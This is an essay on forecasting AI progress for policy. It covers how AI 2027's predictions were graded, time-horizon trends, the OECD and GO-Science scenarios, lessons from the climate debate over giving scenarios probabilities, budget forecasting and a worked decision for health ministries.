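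The title of AI 2027 caused a misunderstanding about dates. In November 2025, its writers added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI when they published, but that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year is the single year with the highest probability, while the median is the date by which the chance reaches 50%. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 4% chance of arriving in 2026, 16% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 9% in 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later decades. Her most likely year is 2027, even though she thinks there is an 84% chance that AGI won't arrive that year, and her median is 2030, when the total first passes 50%.

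This gap between the most likely year and the median appears whenever a forecast has a long tail of late dates, so a story set in the most likely year will look early to anyone who expects a median. Another reason for the gap, according to Lifland, is that the timeline was similar to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. Co-author Scott Alexander's post announcing the story, *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

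### Grading *AI 2027*

In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened, and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The project later put the figure at about 75%.

The total combines very different results. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the writers had expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the story's $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. Compute grew mostly on schedule. The help that AI gave to researchers was behind schedule, largely because the writers had lowered their estimate of how much it was helping at the start.

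The result for time horizons depends on which predicted path they compare against. Progress at 80% success ran at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from their forecasting model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the path on their published graph, which contained an error.

The result also depends on how they averaged the predictions. They averaged by category, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions would have given 75%, and the median prediction was 84%. They rejected the higher figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which they consider a less direct sign of ability. Choosing the less flattering result makes it easier to trust, but they also decided which of their statements counted as measurable predictions.

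Most of the descriptive predictions held up, including that AI agents would impress in demonstrations but be unreliable in practice, though the writers admit that some were easy to make. They wrongly imagined OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind, when the real gap between the leading American companies was about two months at most.

The grade implies new dates for the story's final surge, which begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become 32, so the surge would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. The writers expect compute and the number of researchers to grow more slowly in future, so they moved the 65% dates to mid-2028 through mid-2030. The calculation assumes that one multiplier applies to the whole story, although the pace in 2025 is weak evidence of whether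 AI can automate research in 2028.

### Slow misses, fast misses and ranges that nobody scores

*AI 2027* estimates that a typical path at its story's speed would bring the 80% time horizon to about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. The panel's median was 3.4 hours. The horizon would have to double about every six weeks to get from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours in May to 120 hours in December. With a doubling time of 4.2 months, it would reach about 11 hours, which is three times the panel's median and less than a tenth of the *AI 2027* figure.

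The evidence doesn't support a rule that the truth lies halfway between cautious experts and bolder scenario writers. The panel's recent misses mostly come from one surge in AI ability and investment, so they are closer to one surprise than to several. Kokotajlo's forecasts have missed in both directions. *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote in 2025, was too fast, but a scenario he published in 2021 was too slow. It expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and an AI victory over people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, and both came in late 2022.

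Both groups revised their forecasts after seeing results. Kokotajlo and his co-authors lengthened their timelines during 2025. Between the panel's first and eighth surveys, the average estimate of AI's impact on society by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity.

The OECD's four scenarios have no such record of hits and misses, but they also imply values for dates that have passed. Even in the accelerating scenario, the time horizon of 137 minutes in October 2025 takes seven months to double, which implies about three and a half hours for February 2026. METR's estimate for that month was 12 hours. By this test, all four scenarios were too low, and the panel also erred on the low side. Nobody scored the scenarios as wrong, because the OECD paper gives values only for 2030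 and attaches no probabilities to them.

The range may still contain the right answer for 2030, since it has no upper limit. This makes it hard to prove wrong, but less useful to an official who has to choose a budget. She will weight the scenarios, even if only implicitly, and her weights can be badly wrong. If she has been told nothing about how likely each scenario is, the obvious choice is to weight them equally.

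The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. For three possible outcomes, it is the sum of the squared gaps between each outcome's forecast probability and its result (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't), so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Suppose the panel's 28%, 49% and 23% were the true probabilities.

| What happens by 2030 | Panel's score | Equal weights' score |
|---|---|---|
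| Slow progress | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Moderate progress | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Rapid progress | 0.91 | 0.67 |

The panel's forecast will be more accurate than giving each scenario equal weight only if progress is moderate. If the experts have underestimated progress again, an official who ignored them would have done better. Because FRI published the panel's probabilities, they can be checked against what happens.

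Scenarios can be checked in the same way even without probabilities. Kokotajlo and his co-authors didn't publish a probability for each event in their story, but they could grade it because it contained dated quantities for 2025, only months ahead. The OECD could make its four scenarios checkable by giving a time horizon for each year in each one. Readers would then see by early 2027 which scenarios had already fallen behind the measurements.

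## Climate scenarios and the dispute over giving them probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute assigns probabilities to its AI scenarios, while the OECD declines to. Climate researchers have argued over the same choice since 2000, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 without saying how likely any of them was. Researchers and officials have used those scenarios and their successors for more than twenty years, long enough to show how people treat scenarios published without probabilities, which the AI scenarios are too recent to show.

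### Forty scenarios, "equally sound"

The scenarios appeared in the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES, 2000). The report used six computer models to quantify four storylines about population, economic growth and technology, labelled A1, A2, B1 and B2. It divided A1 into three groups, according to whether the world ran mainly on fossil fuels, mainly on other energy or on a mixture, which made six groups in all. Annual emissions in 2100 are about 30 billion tonnes of carbon in the main A2 scenario and 5.2 billion in the main B1 scenario.

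None of the storylines included new climate policy, much as GO-Science later left out new British policy. The writers made one judgement about which futures deserved attention by excluding the outlying "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios in the existing literature. Beyond that, they stated no preference and assigned no probabilities. They chose an illustrative scenario for each of the six groups and called all six "equally sound" in the IPCC summary box *The Main Characteristics of the Four SRES Storylines*.

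Critics asked what "equally sound" meant. The organisers denied that it meant "equally likely" but gave no other definition, according to *Global-Change Scenarios* (2007), a review by the US Climate Change Science Program. The review described this as frustrating but reasonable. It interpreted the phrase to mean that all six scenarios deserved serious consideration, and noted that the IPCC's job is to assess evidence without reaching policy conclusions.

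### What users do without weights

In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (*Nature*, 2001), the climatologist Stephen Schneider objected to experts withholding probabilities. He argued that a risk is a probability combined with a consequence, so a government that knows only the consequences can't tell how much to spend on avoiding them. If experts don't give probabilities, officials will make up their own. The IPCC (2007) summarised his further argument that officials would do this without the techniques experts have for controlling well-known biases in judgement.

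Different ways of making up weights for the scenarios give different probabilities. Giving the four SRES families equal weight, and dividing A1's share equally among its three groups, puts the chance of the fossil-fuel-intensive A1 future at one in twelve. Giving all six groups equal weight puts it at one in six. The two estimates differ only because the scenarios are grouped differently, since both rest on the same knowledge about coal.

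Schneider was right about what users would do. The Climate Change Science Program found that many later studies counted scenarios or assumed that every value between the highest and lowest was equally likely. Most used only two or three of the 40 scenarios, which in effect gave the rest a weight of zero. People given three scenarios also tend to ignore the outer two and treat the middle one as a forecast, so many scenario developers prefer to publish an even number. The OECD's set of four avoids this problem, but the first *International AI Safety Report* described three speeds of progress, with "rapid" in the middle.

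The IPCC had projected warming of 1.4°C to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100 without saying how likely any part of the range was. In *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*, Wigley and Raper (2001) assigned probabilities to five uncertain factors, including emissions and the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide, and ran a simple climate model 109,375 times to cover every combination of the values they had chosen. They found a 90% chance of warming between 1.7°C and 4.9°C, with a median of about 3.1°C, and a 0.6% chance of exceeding the IPCC's upper limit of 5.8°C.

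The top of the range was so unlikely because it needed both very high emissions and a very sensitive climate. Wigley and Raper gave equal weight to 35 of the SRES scenarios, so the highest one had less than a 3% chance before they considered the climate's response. They justified the equal weights by quoting the IPCC's statement that no scenario was the most likely, although the IPCC had refused to weight the scenarios less than a year earlier.

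Wigley and Raper tried two probability distributions for climate sensitivity and showed that the choice hardly mattered. They kept equal weights on the emissions scenarios, although they found that uncertainty about emissions affected warming about as much as uncertainty about sensitivity did. They acknowledged that the equal weights needed checking, and suggested that controls on ozone pollution alone might noticeably reduce warming in the highest scenarios. The calculation behind their 90% figure is sound, but it depends on equal weights that nobody had defended.

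### The case against weights

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the SRES scenarios, answered Schneider a few weeks later. In the one-line summary of *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001), they urged scientists to research all potential outcomes and "not try to guess which is likeliest to occur". Emissions in 2100 depend on choices that people haven't made yet about family size, energy and politics, and nobody can repeat the century to count how often each choice comes up. A probability for a scenario would therefore present someone's opinion as a scientific finding. The IPCC's *Scenarios*, a 2001 chapter on the research behind such projections, also stated that "long-range indeterminism" prevents anyone from assigning probabilities rigorously.

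Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) develop the argument further in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*. They point out that experts routinely underestimate uncertainty and that officials tend to treat any published distribution as the true odds. Past trends are also a poor basis for probabilities, they add, because the 21st century may differ from the 20th as much as the 20th did from the 19th. They prefer to start from a policy and look for the futures in which it fails.

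Nakicenovic and his co-authors called probabilities valuable for climate sensitivity but less convincing for the social and economic forces behind emissions. Nakicenovic had helped derive distributions for some of these forces, so he knew it could be done, but they doubted that governments should build policy on the results.

Robinson, an expert reviewer of the American report, objected for a different reason. He argued for scenarios that openly describe futures people might want to reach, a practice that began in the 1970s in opposition to the energy forecasts of the time. The probability that such a future would come about by default is irrelevant to people choosing which future to aim for.

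The Climate Change Science Program weighed these arguments and concluded that the case for probabilities depends on the kind of scenario, a more useful answer than either side's. If a scenario is only a path for one quantity, such as emissions, it makes sense to ask how likely the result is to fall between two paths, and officials who have to manage risks need the answer. If the scenario is a detailed story, a precise percentage has no clear meaning because nobody can say where one story ends and the next begins. Even then, developers could call one story "more likely" than another. The program thought this especially worthwhile when scenarios have many different users who can't question the developers.

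SRES caused so much trouble partly because it presented its scenarios as stories, while most users took only the emissions figures. The AI scenarios have the same ambiguity. The OECD's four futures describe memory, autonomy and robots, but each also has a task length that people can quote without the rest. GO-Science's Slow Burn and Open Frontier assume the same AI but differ in who controls it and how safe it is, so no single number could distinguish them.

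Some climate researchers settled on combining scenarios with conditional probabilities as a compromise. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, concluded that "the jury is still out" but saw scope for this approach. *Uncertainty Ranges for the IPCC SRES Scenarios* (2007), a chapter of a Dutch doctoral thesis, estimated the probabilities of different emissions levels within each scenario, without assigning probabilities to the scenarios themselves.

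### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

Around 2011, climate modellers replaced the SRES scenarios with four pathways, each numbered by the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other human influences would trap in 2100, in watts per square metre. The highest was RCP8.5. Its developers based it on a world with rapid population growth, slow technical progress, heavy use of coal and no climate policy, and it lay near the top of the published range. Like the SRES scenarios, the pathways had no probabilities attached. Many scientists and journalists nevertheless described RCP8.5 as "business as usual", meaning what would happen without further action on climate change.

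In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (*Nature*, 2020), Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued that RCP8.5 had been an unlikely high-end case from the start. It required coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100, and the falling cost of clean energy made that less plausible every year. Policies already in place pointed to warming of about 3°C by 2100, while RCP8.5 implied nearly 5°C. They worried that people who mistook the worst case for the expected one would overestimate the difficulty of cutting emissions and give up.

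Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues replied the same year in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They calculated that total emissions since 2005 had been within 1% of the pathway, and judged it the best match until the middle of the century. Hausfather and Peters answered that land use emissions accounted for part of the match, and that energy forecasts already projected much lower fossil fuel emissions. Their argument is stronger for the long term, because the four pathways start close together and total emissions to date are weak evidence about 2100. The defenders of RCP8.5 had a better point about the carbon cycle. If warming makes soils and forests release more carbon, carbon dioxide could reach very high concentrations even with lower emissions. Hausfather and Peters also accepted this possibility.

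Probabilities might not have prevented the confusion over RCP8.5. In 2018, the economists Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus used forecasts of long-run economic growth to put the chance of exceeding RCP8.5's concentrations at more than 35%. If the IPCC had published that figure, it would have given the "business as usual" label more authority. Grübler and Nakicenovic could cite this as the kind of false precision they had feared. RCP8.5 most needed a plain label identifying it as an upper extreme, which its developers could have added without calculating anything.

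The IPCC has commented on the likelihood of high-emission scenarios in the text of its reports, though not in the charts, without assigning probabilities to the full set. Its 2021 report on the physical science kept SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, and attached no likelihood to the scenarios in general, but one chapter judged the likelihood of emissions that high to be low because of recent developments in energy. In its 2022 report on cutting emissions, the IPCC wrote that high-end scenarios had become considerably less likely but that it couldn't rule them out.

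Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues lowered the top of the range in the newest set of scenarios, which will feed the next round of climate models. They judged that emissions as high as SSP5-8.5 had become implausible, given the price of renewable energy, existing climate policy and recent emissions. They didn't give the remaining scenarios probabilities, but dropping a scenario is a judgement about likelihood, since it treats the scenario's probability as roughly zero.

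The top of the climate range, RCP8.5, became implausible after about a decade, and its readers overestimated emissions. In AI, the bottom of the range became implausible when METR's measurements passed the OECD's figure for stalled progress in the month of publication, so an official who planned around that figure would have underestimated AI. Both sets of scenarios needed a date by which someone would check whether the extremes were still plausible.

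### Why climate sensitivity has a likelihood

The IPCC has been much more willing to state likelihoods for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide, than for scenarios. In 2007, it judged that sensitivity was "likely" between 2°C and 4.5°C, with about 3°C the most likely value, as quoted by Pearce (2013). Its 2013 report gave a range without a single best figure. In 2021, it narrowed the likely range to between 2.5°C and 4°C and went back to a best estimate of 3°C. The IPCC uses "likely" to mean a chance of at least two in three, which differs slightly from the definition on the British yardstick.

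Climate sensitivity is a property of the planet that doesn't depend on human decisions, and past warming provides evidence about it. One study that Lempert and colleagues describe ran a simple climate model with many possible sensitivities, compared the results with temperatures since 1856, and gave more weight to sensitivities that reproduced the record well. The resulting range was wider than the IPCC's at the time, which supports the warning that experts underestimate uncertainty.

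Climate sensitivity was also once an unweighted range, so the contrast with emissions is less sharp than it looks. For years the IPCC gave a range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C without a confidence level, and Wigley and Raper had to assume that it was a 90% interval. Researchers could eventually assign probabilities to sensitivity because it is a physical quantity, but only once they had enough evidence.

### Which of the two AI progress resembles

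AI progress is partly like emissions and partly like climate sensitivity. Companies and governments decide how much money and electricity and how many chips go into AI. The results of a given amount of compute and research are closer to a fact about the technology, which developers discover and can't choose.

Climate scientists connect the two parts with a simple formula. Eventual warming is roughly S × log₂(C/C₀), where S is the sensitivity and C/C₀ is the rise in carbon dioxide relative to its starting level. If carbon dioxide doubles, warming is S, and if it quadruples, warming is 2S. A similar formula for AI would be

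log₂(H/H₀) = k × log₂(E/E₀)

where H is the time horizon, E is effective compute and k is the yield, meaning the number of times the horizon doubles for each doubling of effective compute.

The growth rates in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* allow a rough estimate of k. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold, or 3.9 doublings a year. If the horizon doubles every seven months, k is about 0.44, and if it doubles every four months, k is about 0.77. The table uses these values of k to project a 12-hour horizon four years ahead. The first row keeps the fivefold growth in compute. The second is a hypothetical case in which investors lose patience and compute only doubles each year, while algorithms still improve threefold.

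| Growth in training compute | Yield of 0.44 | Yield of 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year | About 1,400 hours | About 49,000 hours |
| Twofold a year | About 280 hours | About 2,900 hours |

The rows depend on choices by investors and ministers, while the columns depend on the technology, so a government could ask experts for the probability of each column without asking them to predict those choices. It would then have a forecast for each row, much like the Dutch thesis's estimates within each storyline. This is a simplification, because an investment slump would probably also slow improvements in algorithms, which require experiments and therefore compute.

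Scenario writers often combine political choices with technical questions. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of scenarios whose creators cite the IPCC's newer storylines as a model, derives its possible futures from nine yes-or-no factors. One is whether at least 20 countries, including the United States and China, sign a binding agreement to restrict AI development. Another is whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast. The first is a political choice and the second depends mostly on what the technology can do, so readers could learn little about either from a single probability for one of CFG's scenarios.

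Grübler and Nakicenovic's argument applies well to AI policy, perhaps better than it does to emissions. Billions of people contribute to emissions, and their decisions partly average out, but a few companies and two governments make many of the decisions that matter for AI, so one election or export rule could change its path. Investment is partly predictable. Chip factories take years to build, so part of the compute available in 2030 depends on decisions that companies have already made. Lempert and colleagues' warning about how different the next century may be applies less over four years. Wigley and Raper's 90% range for warming since 1990 is 0.7°C wide in 2030, compared with 3.2°C in 2100.

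AI's yield, though it ought to be the easier part to forecast, lacks two features that help with climate sensitivity. The planet's sensitivity changes little over a century, whereas k can change whenever researchers find a new method, as they did with reasoning training. The temperature record also goes back to the 19th century, while the record of time horizons starts in 2019 and relies on a test that is now nearly too easy for the best systems. A third difficulty is that AI may speed up AI research, so that the output feeds back into the inputs, as warming does when it releases more carbon from soils. Wigley and Raper could include the carbon-cycle feedback because the IPCC had estimated its size, and they found that it made little difference. Estimates of the AI feedback are far less settled, and it could make a very large difference.

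The Forecasting Research Institute's panel seems to have underestimated both investment and the time horizon. If choices were unpredictable and yields predictable, only the investment forecast should have been wrong, so the panel's record doesn't show that either is easier to predict.

Schneider's argument applies to both parts, but technical experts can help an official most with yield, because they know things about training methods that she doesn't. They know less about whether Congress will limit chip exports, so a diplomat or political analyst may be a better source on that.

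Whether a probability is useful also depends on the official's role. The Climate Change Science Program distinguished between people who control emissions and people who only have to live with the results. Someone planning a sea wall can't control other people's emissions, so a probability is useful. But if a probability already assumes large cuts, negotiators deciding how far to cut emissions could conclude that they don't need to make any. A hospital planner who wants to know what AI will do in 2030 is in the same position as the sea wall planner, while American officials who write export controls are in the negotiators' position and need to know what would happen under each option.

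### Is uncertainty different from risk?

GO-Science refuses to estimate likelihoods because it distinguishes risk from uncertainty and holds that calculating probabilities can't resolve uncertainty. The economist Frank Knight drew this distinction in 1921, using "risk" for situations with known probabilities and "uncertainty" for those with unknown ones. The economists Heal and Millner classify much of climate change as uncertainty.

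Calculating probabilities doesn't resolve risk either. Someone who knows that a die has a one in six chance of landing on four can decide what odds to accept, but she won't know the result until the die is thrown. GO-Science's claim is therefore true of both risk and uncertainty, so it can't be a reason for treating them differently.

Nobody can calculate the correct probability of an AI scenario, because there is no series of similar cases to count. The same is true of climate sensitivity, since there is only one Earth. The IPCC's *"Objective" and "Subjective" Probabilities are not Always Explicitly Distinguished*, part of its 2001 assessment, describes the endless series of identical trials behind "objective" probability as a heuristic device. The IPCC's ranges for sensitivity are expert judgements constrained by evidence. The amount of evidence is what matters, and it varies by degree,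 which Knight's division into risk and uncertainty obscures.

The British government already puts probabilities on uncertain human choices. The National Cyber Security Centre called a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028 "highly likely", although this depends on what criminals decide to do and there is no long series of comparable attacks from which to calculate a probability. The wide bands of the probability yardstick allow for this, and GO-Science could have used them for its three capability trajectories.

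It has a stronger defence for not giving probabilities to its five full scenarios, because they combine six factors with vague boundaries. *Global-Change Scenarios* supports not assigning precise probabilities to scenarios of this kind. A government also doesn't need probabilities for every decision, since some measures are worth taking in all five scenarios. Smith and Stern (2011) argue about climate policy that scientists' inability to supply probabilities "does not prevent rational action".

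## Making policy against several scenarios at once

Most policies do well in some scenarios and badly in others, so measures worth taking in every scenario are hard to find. GO-Science recommends stress testing, backcasting and considering shocks to officials who use its scenarios.

### Stress tests, backcasting and shocks

In a stress test, officials check a policy against each scenario and ask where it fails, who gains or loses, and what they would have to change. For example, a health ministry might want to sign a ten-year contract with an American company for an AI system that writes up hospital consultations. GO-Science's scenarios are detailed enough to test this plan.

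| Scenario | The contract in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Slow Burn | After a market correction in 2028, suppliers compete on price, so the hospitals overpay |
| Open Frontier | Hospitals could adapt a freely available model that is nearly as good, for much less money |
| Augmented Growth | The system works well, but computing power is scarce and hospitals have to ration its use |
| Transformation Economy | Two American companies hold nearly the whole market, and a smaller supplier may have collapsed |
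| Take-Off | The American government controls the best systems, and the public gets versions about six months behind |

A right to leave the contract early would help in most of these scenarios, as would keeping patient records in a format that other suppliers' systems can read. GO-Science suggests prioritizing actions like these, which recur across scenarios.

Backcasting starts from a future that officials want and works back to the present. If the ministry wants every hospital to be able to change supplier within six months by 2030, it might need a trial switch in 2029, a common record format in 2028 and the right contract terms in 2027. GO-Science asks officials to separate what Britain controls, such as its contracts, from what it can only influence, such as American rules on access to AI. Backcasting doesn't depend on how likely the preferred future is, as Robinson argued about climate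 scenarios.

The third exercise is to consider how a surprise would disrupt the policy. GO-Science gives three examples of surprises. Government checks on AI systems might fail because nobody can test a general system in every use. Large technology companies might lose their lead, or countries might agree on safety standards.

GO-Science describes shocks as "low probability, high impact events" and tells officials to ask whether one would make certain scenarios more or less likely. It declined to estimate likelihoods itself, so it leaves that to its readers. An official can judge that a shock makes Take-Off more likely without knowing how likely it was before, but she can't tell whether the change is large enough to justify a new plan.

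### The health department's three futures

According to GO-Science, government departments used its first scenarios widely, and thirteen departments and agencies contributed to workshops for the new set. Its 2026 report describes one use in detail, by the Department of Health and Social Care.

The department kept GO-Science's framework but treated high AI capability as given. In its view, the strategic question for health is how Britain uses and governs advanced AI and captures its value, rather than whether such AI will exist. It then adapted the other uncertainties. Under adoption, for example, it asked whether using AI would build British capability or lock the health service into one supplier's platform. Under global cooperation, it asked whether Britain would build its AI or buy it.

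It kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future. It examined how each would affect the health system, social care, patients, staff and equality. Officials also interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI industry to find out whether the scenarios were credible and what was missing from them.

There are good reasons for this approach. Three scenarios are easier to study closely than five, and a department looking for the point at which hospitals can't cope will probably find it sooner in scenarios where AI changes more. The department also has little influence over the speed of AI progress in California.

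But removing both scenarios in which progress slows has the same effect as giving slow progress a probability of zero. That is hard to reconcile with the Forecasting Research Institute's average of 28% for its slow scenario, although that figure isn't a probability for Slow Burn or Open Frontier. AI capability still varies across the remaining scenarios and is far higher in Take-Off than in the other two.

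The department was worried about being locked into one supplier, but it dropped Open Frontier, the scenario in which switching would be easiest. Besides losing the department's easiest cases, the analysis for this hypothetical contract would largely lose the argument for being free to move to a cheap open model and Open Frontier's warning about frequent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

*The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, shows how a period of slow progress can end badly. In its "Plateau" scenario, AI developers run short of good data and investors lose interest. In one ending, people have time to adapt. In the other, a last large training run succeeds, a rival releases a similar model that anyone can download, and hackers strip out its safeguards. Ransomware then cripples logistics networks and local governments. The think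 tank kept this scenario even though it considers futures without disruption unlikely.

GO-Science doesn't say whether the health department changed any policy as a result, so readers can't judge whether the exercise improved its decisions. The department could find out by recording its plans before and after such an exercise and checking a few years later whether the failures it identified had occurred. Keeping Slow Burn or Open Frontier would have meant one more round of analysis.

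### A budget needs one central figure

The British Treasury sets one budget and can't balance it separately for each of five scenarios. The law requires the Office for Budget Responsibility, the independent body that produces the government's economic forecasts, to assess whether ministers are likely to meet their targets for borrowing and debt. The office says this obliges it to produce "a precise forecast for a set of very uncertain outcomes".

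The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, forecasts that the government will meet its main target, a surplus on the current budget in 2029–30, by £15 billion. It also estimates that productivity growth half a percentage point higher than expected could reduce borrowing by £50 billion, and growth half a point lower could increase it by £40 billion. Both changes are far larger than the margin.

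AI is a small part of the productivity forecast. According to Resultsense (2025), the office estimated in November 2025 that AI would add 0.2 percentage points to productivity growth by 2030. Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reported that the office thought AI could add as much as 0.8 points within ten years, but called the effect highly uncertain and expected most of it in the second half of the decade.

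The Resolution Foundation's *Trend setters* calculates that cutting annual productivity growth by 0.2 points would leave a £14 billion hole in the budget in 2029–30. AI's contribution would probably build up gradually. If it was expected to rise evenly to 0.2 points over four years but never appeared, the loss would be about £9 billion by simple proportion. That is more than half of the £15 billion margin, although the estimate of AI's contribution predates the margin by almost a year.

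The Office for Budget Responsibility has often been wrong about productivity growth. It lowered its medium-term assumption from about 2.2% a year to 1¼% over ten years because growth kept falling short of its forecasts, according to its *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity*. Its upside scenario, 1.2% a year from 2025 to 2029, is only a little more than half the rate it once considered most likely, though the two figures cover different periods. In November 2025 it cut its expectation by another 0.3 percentage points, according to the BBC's *UK growth forecasts lowered from next year*.

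Before that cut, the Institute for Fiscal Studies (2025) called the productivity assumption "perhaps the single biggest forecast judgement" the office would make. The institute expected total factor productivity, which measures how efficiently the economy uses labour and capital, to grow by 0.4% a year by 2030, whereas in March the office had assumed 1%. The gap is three times the size of the AI estimate.

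The Office for Budget Responsibility considers its analysis of uncertainty as important as its central forecast, and its *Forecasting productivity* (2025) sets out alternative scenarios beside the central one. But ministers' targets depend on the central forecast, so that figure has the most influence on the budget. The chancellor also treated the 2025 growth forecasts as something to outdo, telling Parliament "we will beat them again".

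In July 2025, an MP asked the chancellor to request a scenario in which AI accelerated productivity. The Treasury replied that all judgements about AI's effects on the forecast were for the Office for Budget Responsibility (Parallel Parliament, *Economic Situation*, 2025).

A single productivity figure also can't represent some of GO-Science's scenarios. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) assumes in its calculation that faster productivity growth reduces borrowing. In Transformation Economy, productivity rises dramatically, but taxes on wages bring in less, welfare costs more and most of the profits go abroad. A chancellor who expected higher productivity to close the deficit could see it grow instead. The OBR has begun to look at this connection in *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), which includes a box on how AI could affect tax receipts and workers' share of national income.

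That July report covers the next 50 years, and the office presents its scenarios as illustrations of future pressures and warns readers not to treat them as forecasts. In the baseline, health spending rises from 8% of national income in 2030–31 to 13% in 2075–76. If better technology or persistent cost control removed the pressures other than an ageing population, spending would reach only about 9%. The office therefore publishes a central forecast for a five-year budget and scenarios for long-term planning.

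### How people respond to ranges and single numbers

The economist Charles Manski calls publishing a precise estimate without stating its uncertainty "incredible certitude". He often cites the Congressional Budget Office, which calculates the cost of proposed American laws. In March 2010, it estimated that health care reform would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The figure depended on many uncertain assumptions about how employers, insurers and patients would respond to the law, and Manski would have given Congress a range instead of the single number it received.

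A legislature that compares every bill with a fixed spending limit needs a figure that both parties accept, and a range lets each side quote the end it prefers. Manski answers that hiding the uncertainty also hides a reason to proceed carefully. Legislators who know that an estimate is weak may decide to try several policies on a small scale and learn which works.

Officials sometimes fear that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles, David Spiegelhalter and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, and published the results in 2020. Participants read figures on subjects such as migration and global warming, some with a statement of uncertainty and some without. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty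 was expressed in words instead of a numerical range.

In other experiments, the psychologists Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc asked people to decide whether to treat roads against ice, based on a forecast of the night's temperature. Participants who also saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than those who saw only the temperature, and their decisions suffered less when the forecasts were wrong.

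These results support publishing probabilities, but they provide little evidence about unweighted scenarios. Road crews can learn how far to trust a forecast because they face the same choice every winter night. A minister planning for 2030 can't learn this way because she will see only one outcome. Experience with climate scenarios is closer to her situation, and many users of unweighted ones counted them, picked the middle one or used only two or three.

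### Starting from the plan

Robert Lempert, one of the researchers who argued against putting probabilities on emissions, developed a method called robust decision making with colleagues at RAND. Analysts start with a plan and use a computer model to test it under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They look for what the failures have in common, then change the plan and test it again. They consider how likely the remaining failures are only at the end. RAND and the American government used the method to study water shortages in the Colorado River basin.

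This makes the question about probability easier to answer, because an official only has to decide whether the chance of a take-off is above or below the value at which she would choose a different plan. People who disagree about the exact number can often agree about that. Robust decision making is also less likely than a stress test to leave out a future that matters to hospitals, because it looks for scenarios in which the plan does badly instead of using ones that someone else has already chosen.

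The method still relies on analysts to choose how far each assumption can vary, so it misses failures that would occur only in extreme cases they left out. Robust plans also tend to cost more than the best plan for any one future, because they include protection that may prove unnecessary. For AI policy, the largest obstacle may be the simulation model, because no one understands how a better AI system changes a hospital nearly as well as engineers understand how rainfall fills a reservoir.

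Policymakers can spread the cost of protection by doing part of the work now and the rest when a measured sign appears. Under its plan for the Thames Estuary, the Environment Agency monitors sea level and other indicators, and can bring forward or postpone decisions about flood defences, including the future of the Thames Barrier. GO-Science likewise asks officials what they would measure to know which scenario was approaching, but leaves the choice to them.

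The sign has to appear early enough to act on. Suppose a ministry needs 18 months to protect its hospitals, and the protection becomes urgent when AI's time horizon, the length of software task it can complete half the time, reaches 160 hours. If the time horizon doubles every 4.6 months, it grows 15-fold in 18 months, so the ministry has to start when it reaches about 11 hours. If it doubles every 6.6 months, the ministry can wait until about 24 hours. METR's estimate for February 2026 was 12 hours, so the ministry should already have started by then if the faster rate is right, but could have waited if the slower one is.

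A ministry that uses a trigger therefore still has to forecast, though forecasting the growth rate over 18 months is easier than forecasting it to 2030. It also needs a test that still works at the chosen level, and METR's measurements were already unreliable at 24 hours. The ministry could use several signs, such as successful attacks on well-defended test networks and incidents in its own hospitals, so that it could still be warned if one test failed.

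### A worked decision

In this invented example, a health ministry must decide how much to spend protecting hospitals from disruption by AI, such as cyberattacks and the failure of important suppliers. It can prepare fully now, wait, or prepare partly now and do the rest if a trigger occurs. The table gives the total loss in billions of pounds, including the cost of preparing and the damage that still happens.

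| Option | Slow progress | Continued progress | Take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare fully | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| Wait | 1 | 8 | 30 |
| Prepare partly, with a trigger | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Waiting is best if progress is slow, because the ministry saves the money. If progress takes off, waiting costs three times as much as full preparation. The trigger option costs the same as full preparation if progress continues, and its cost falls between those of the other two options in the remaining cases.

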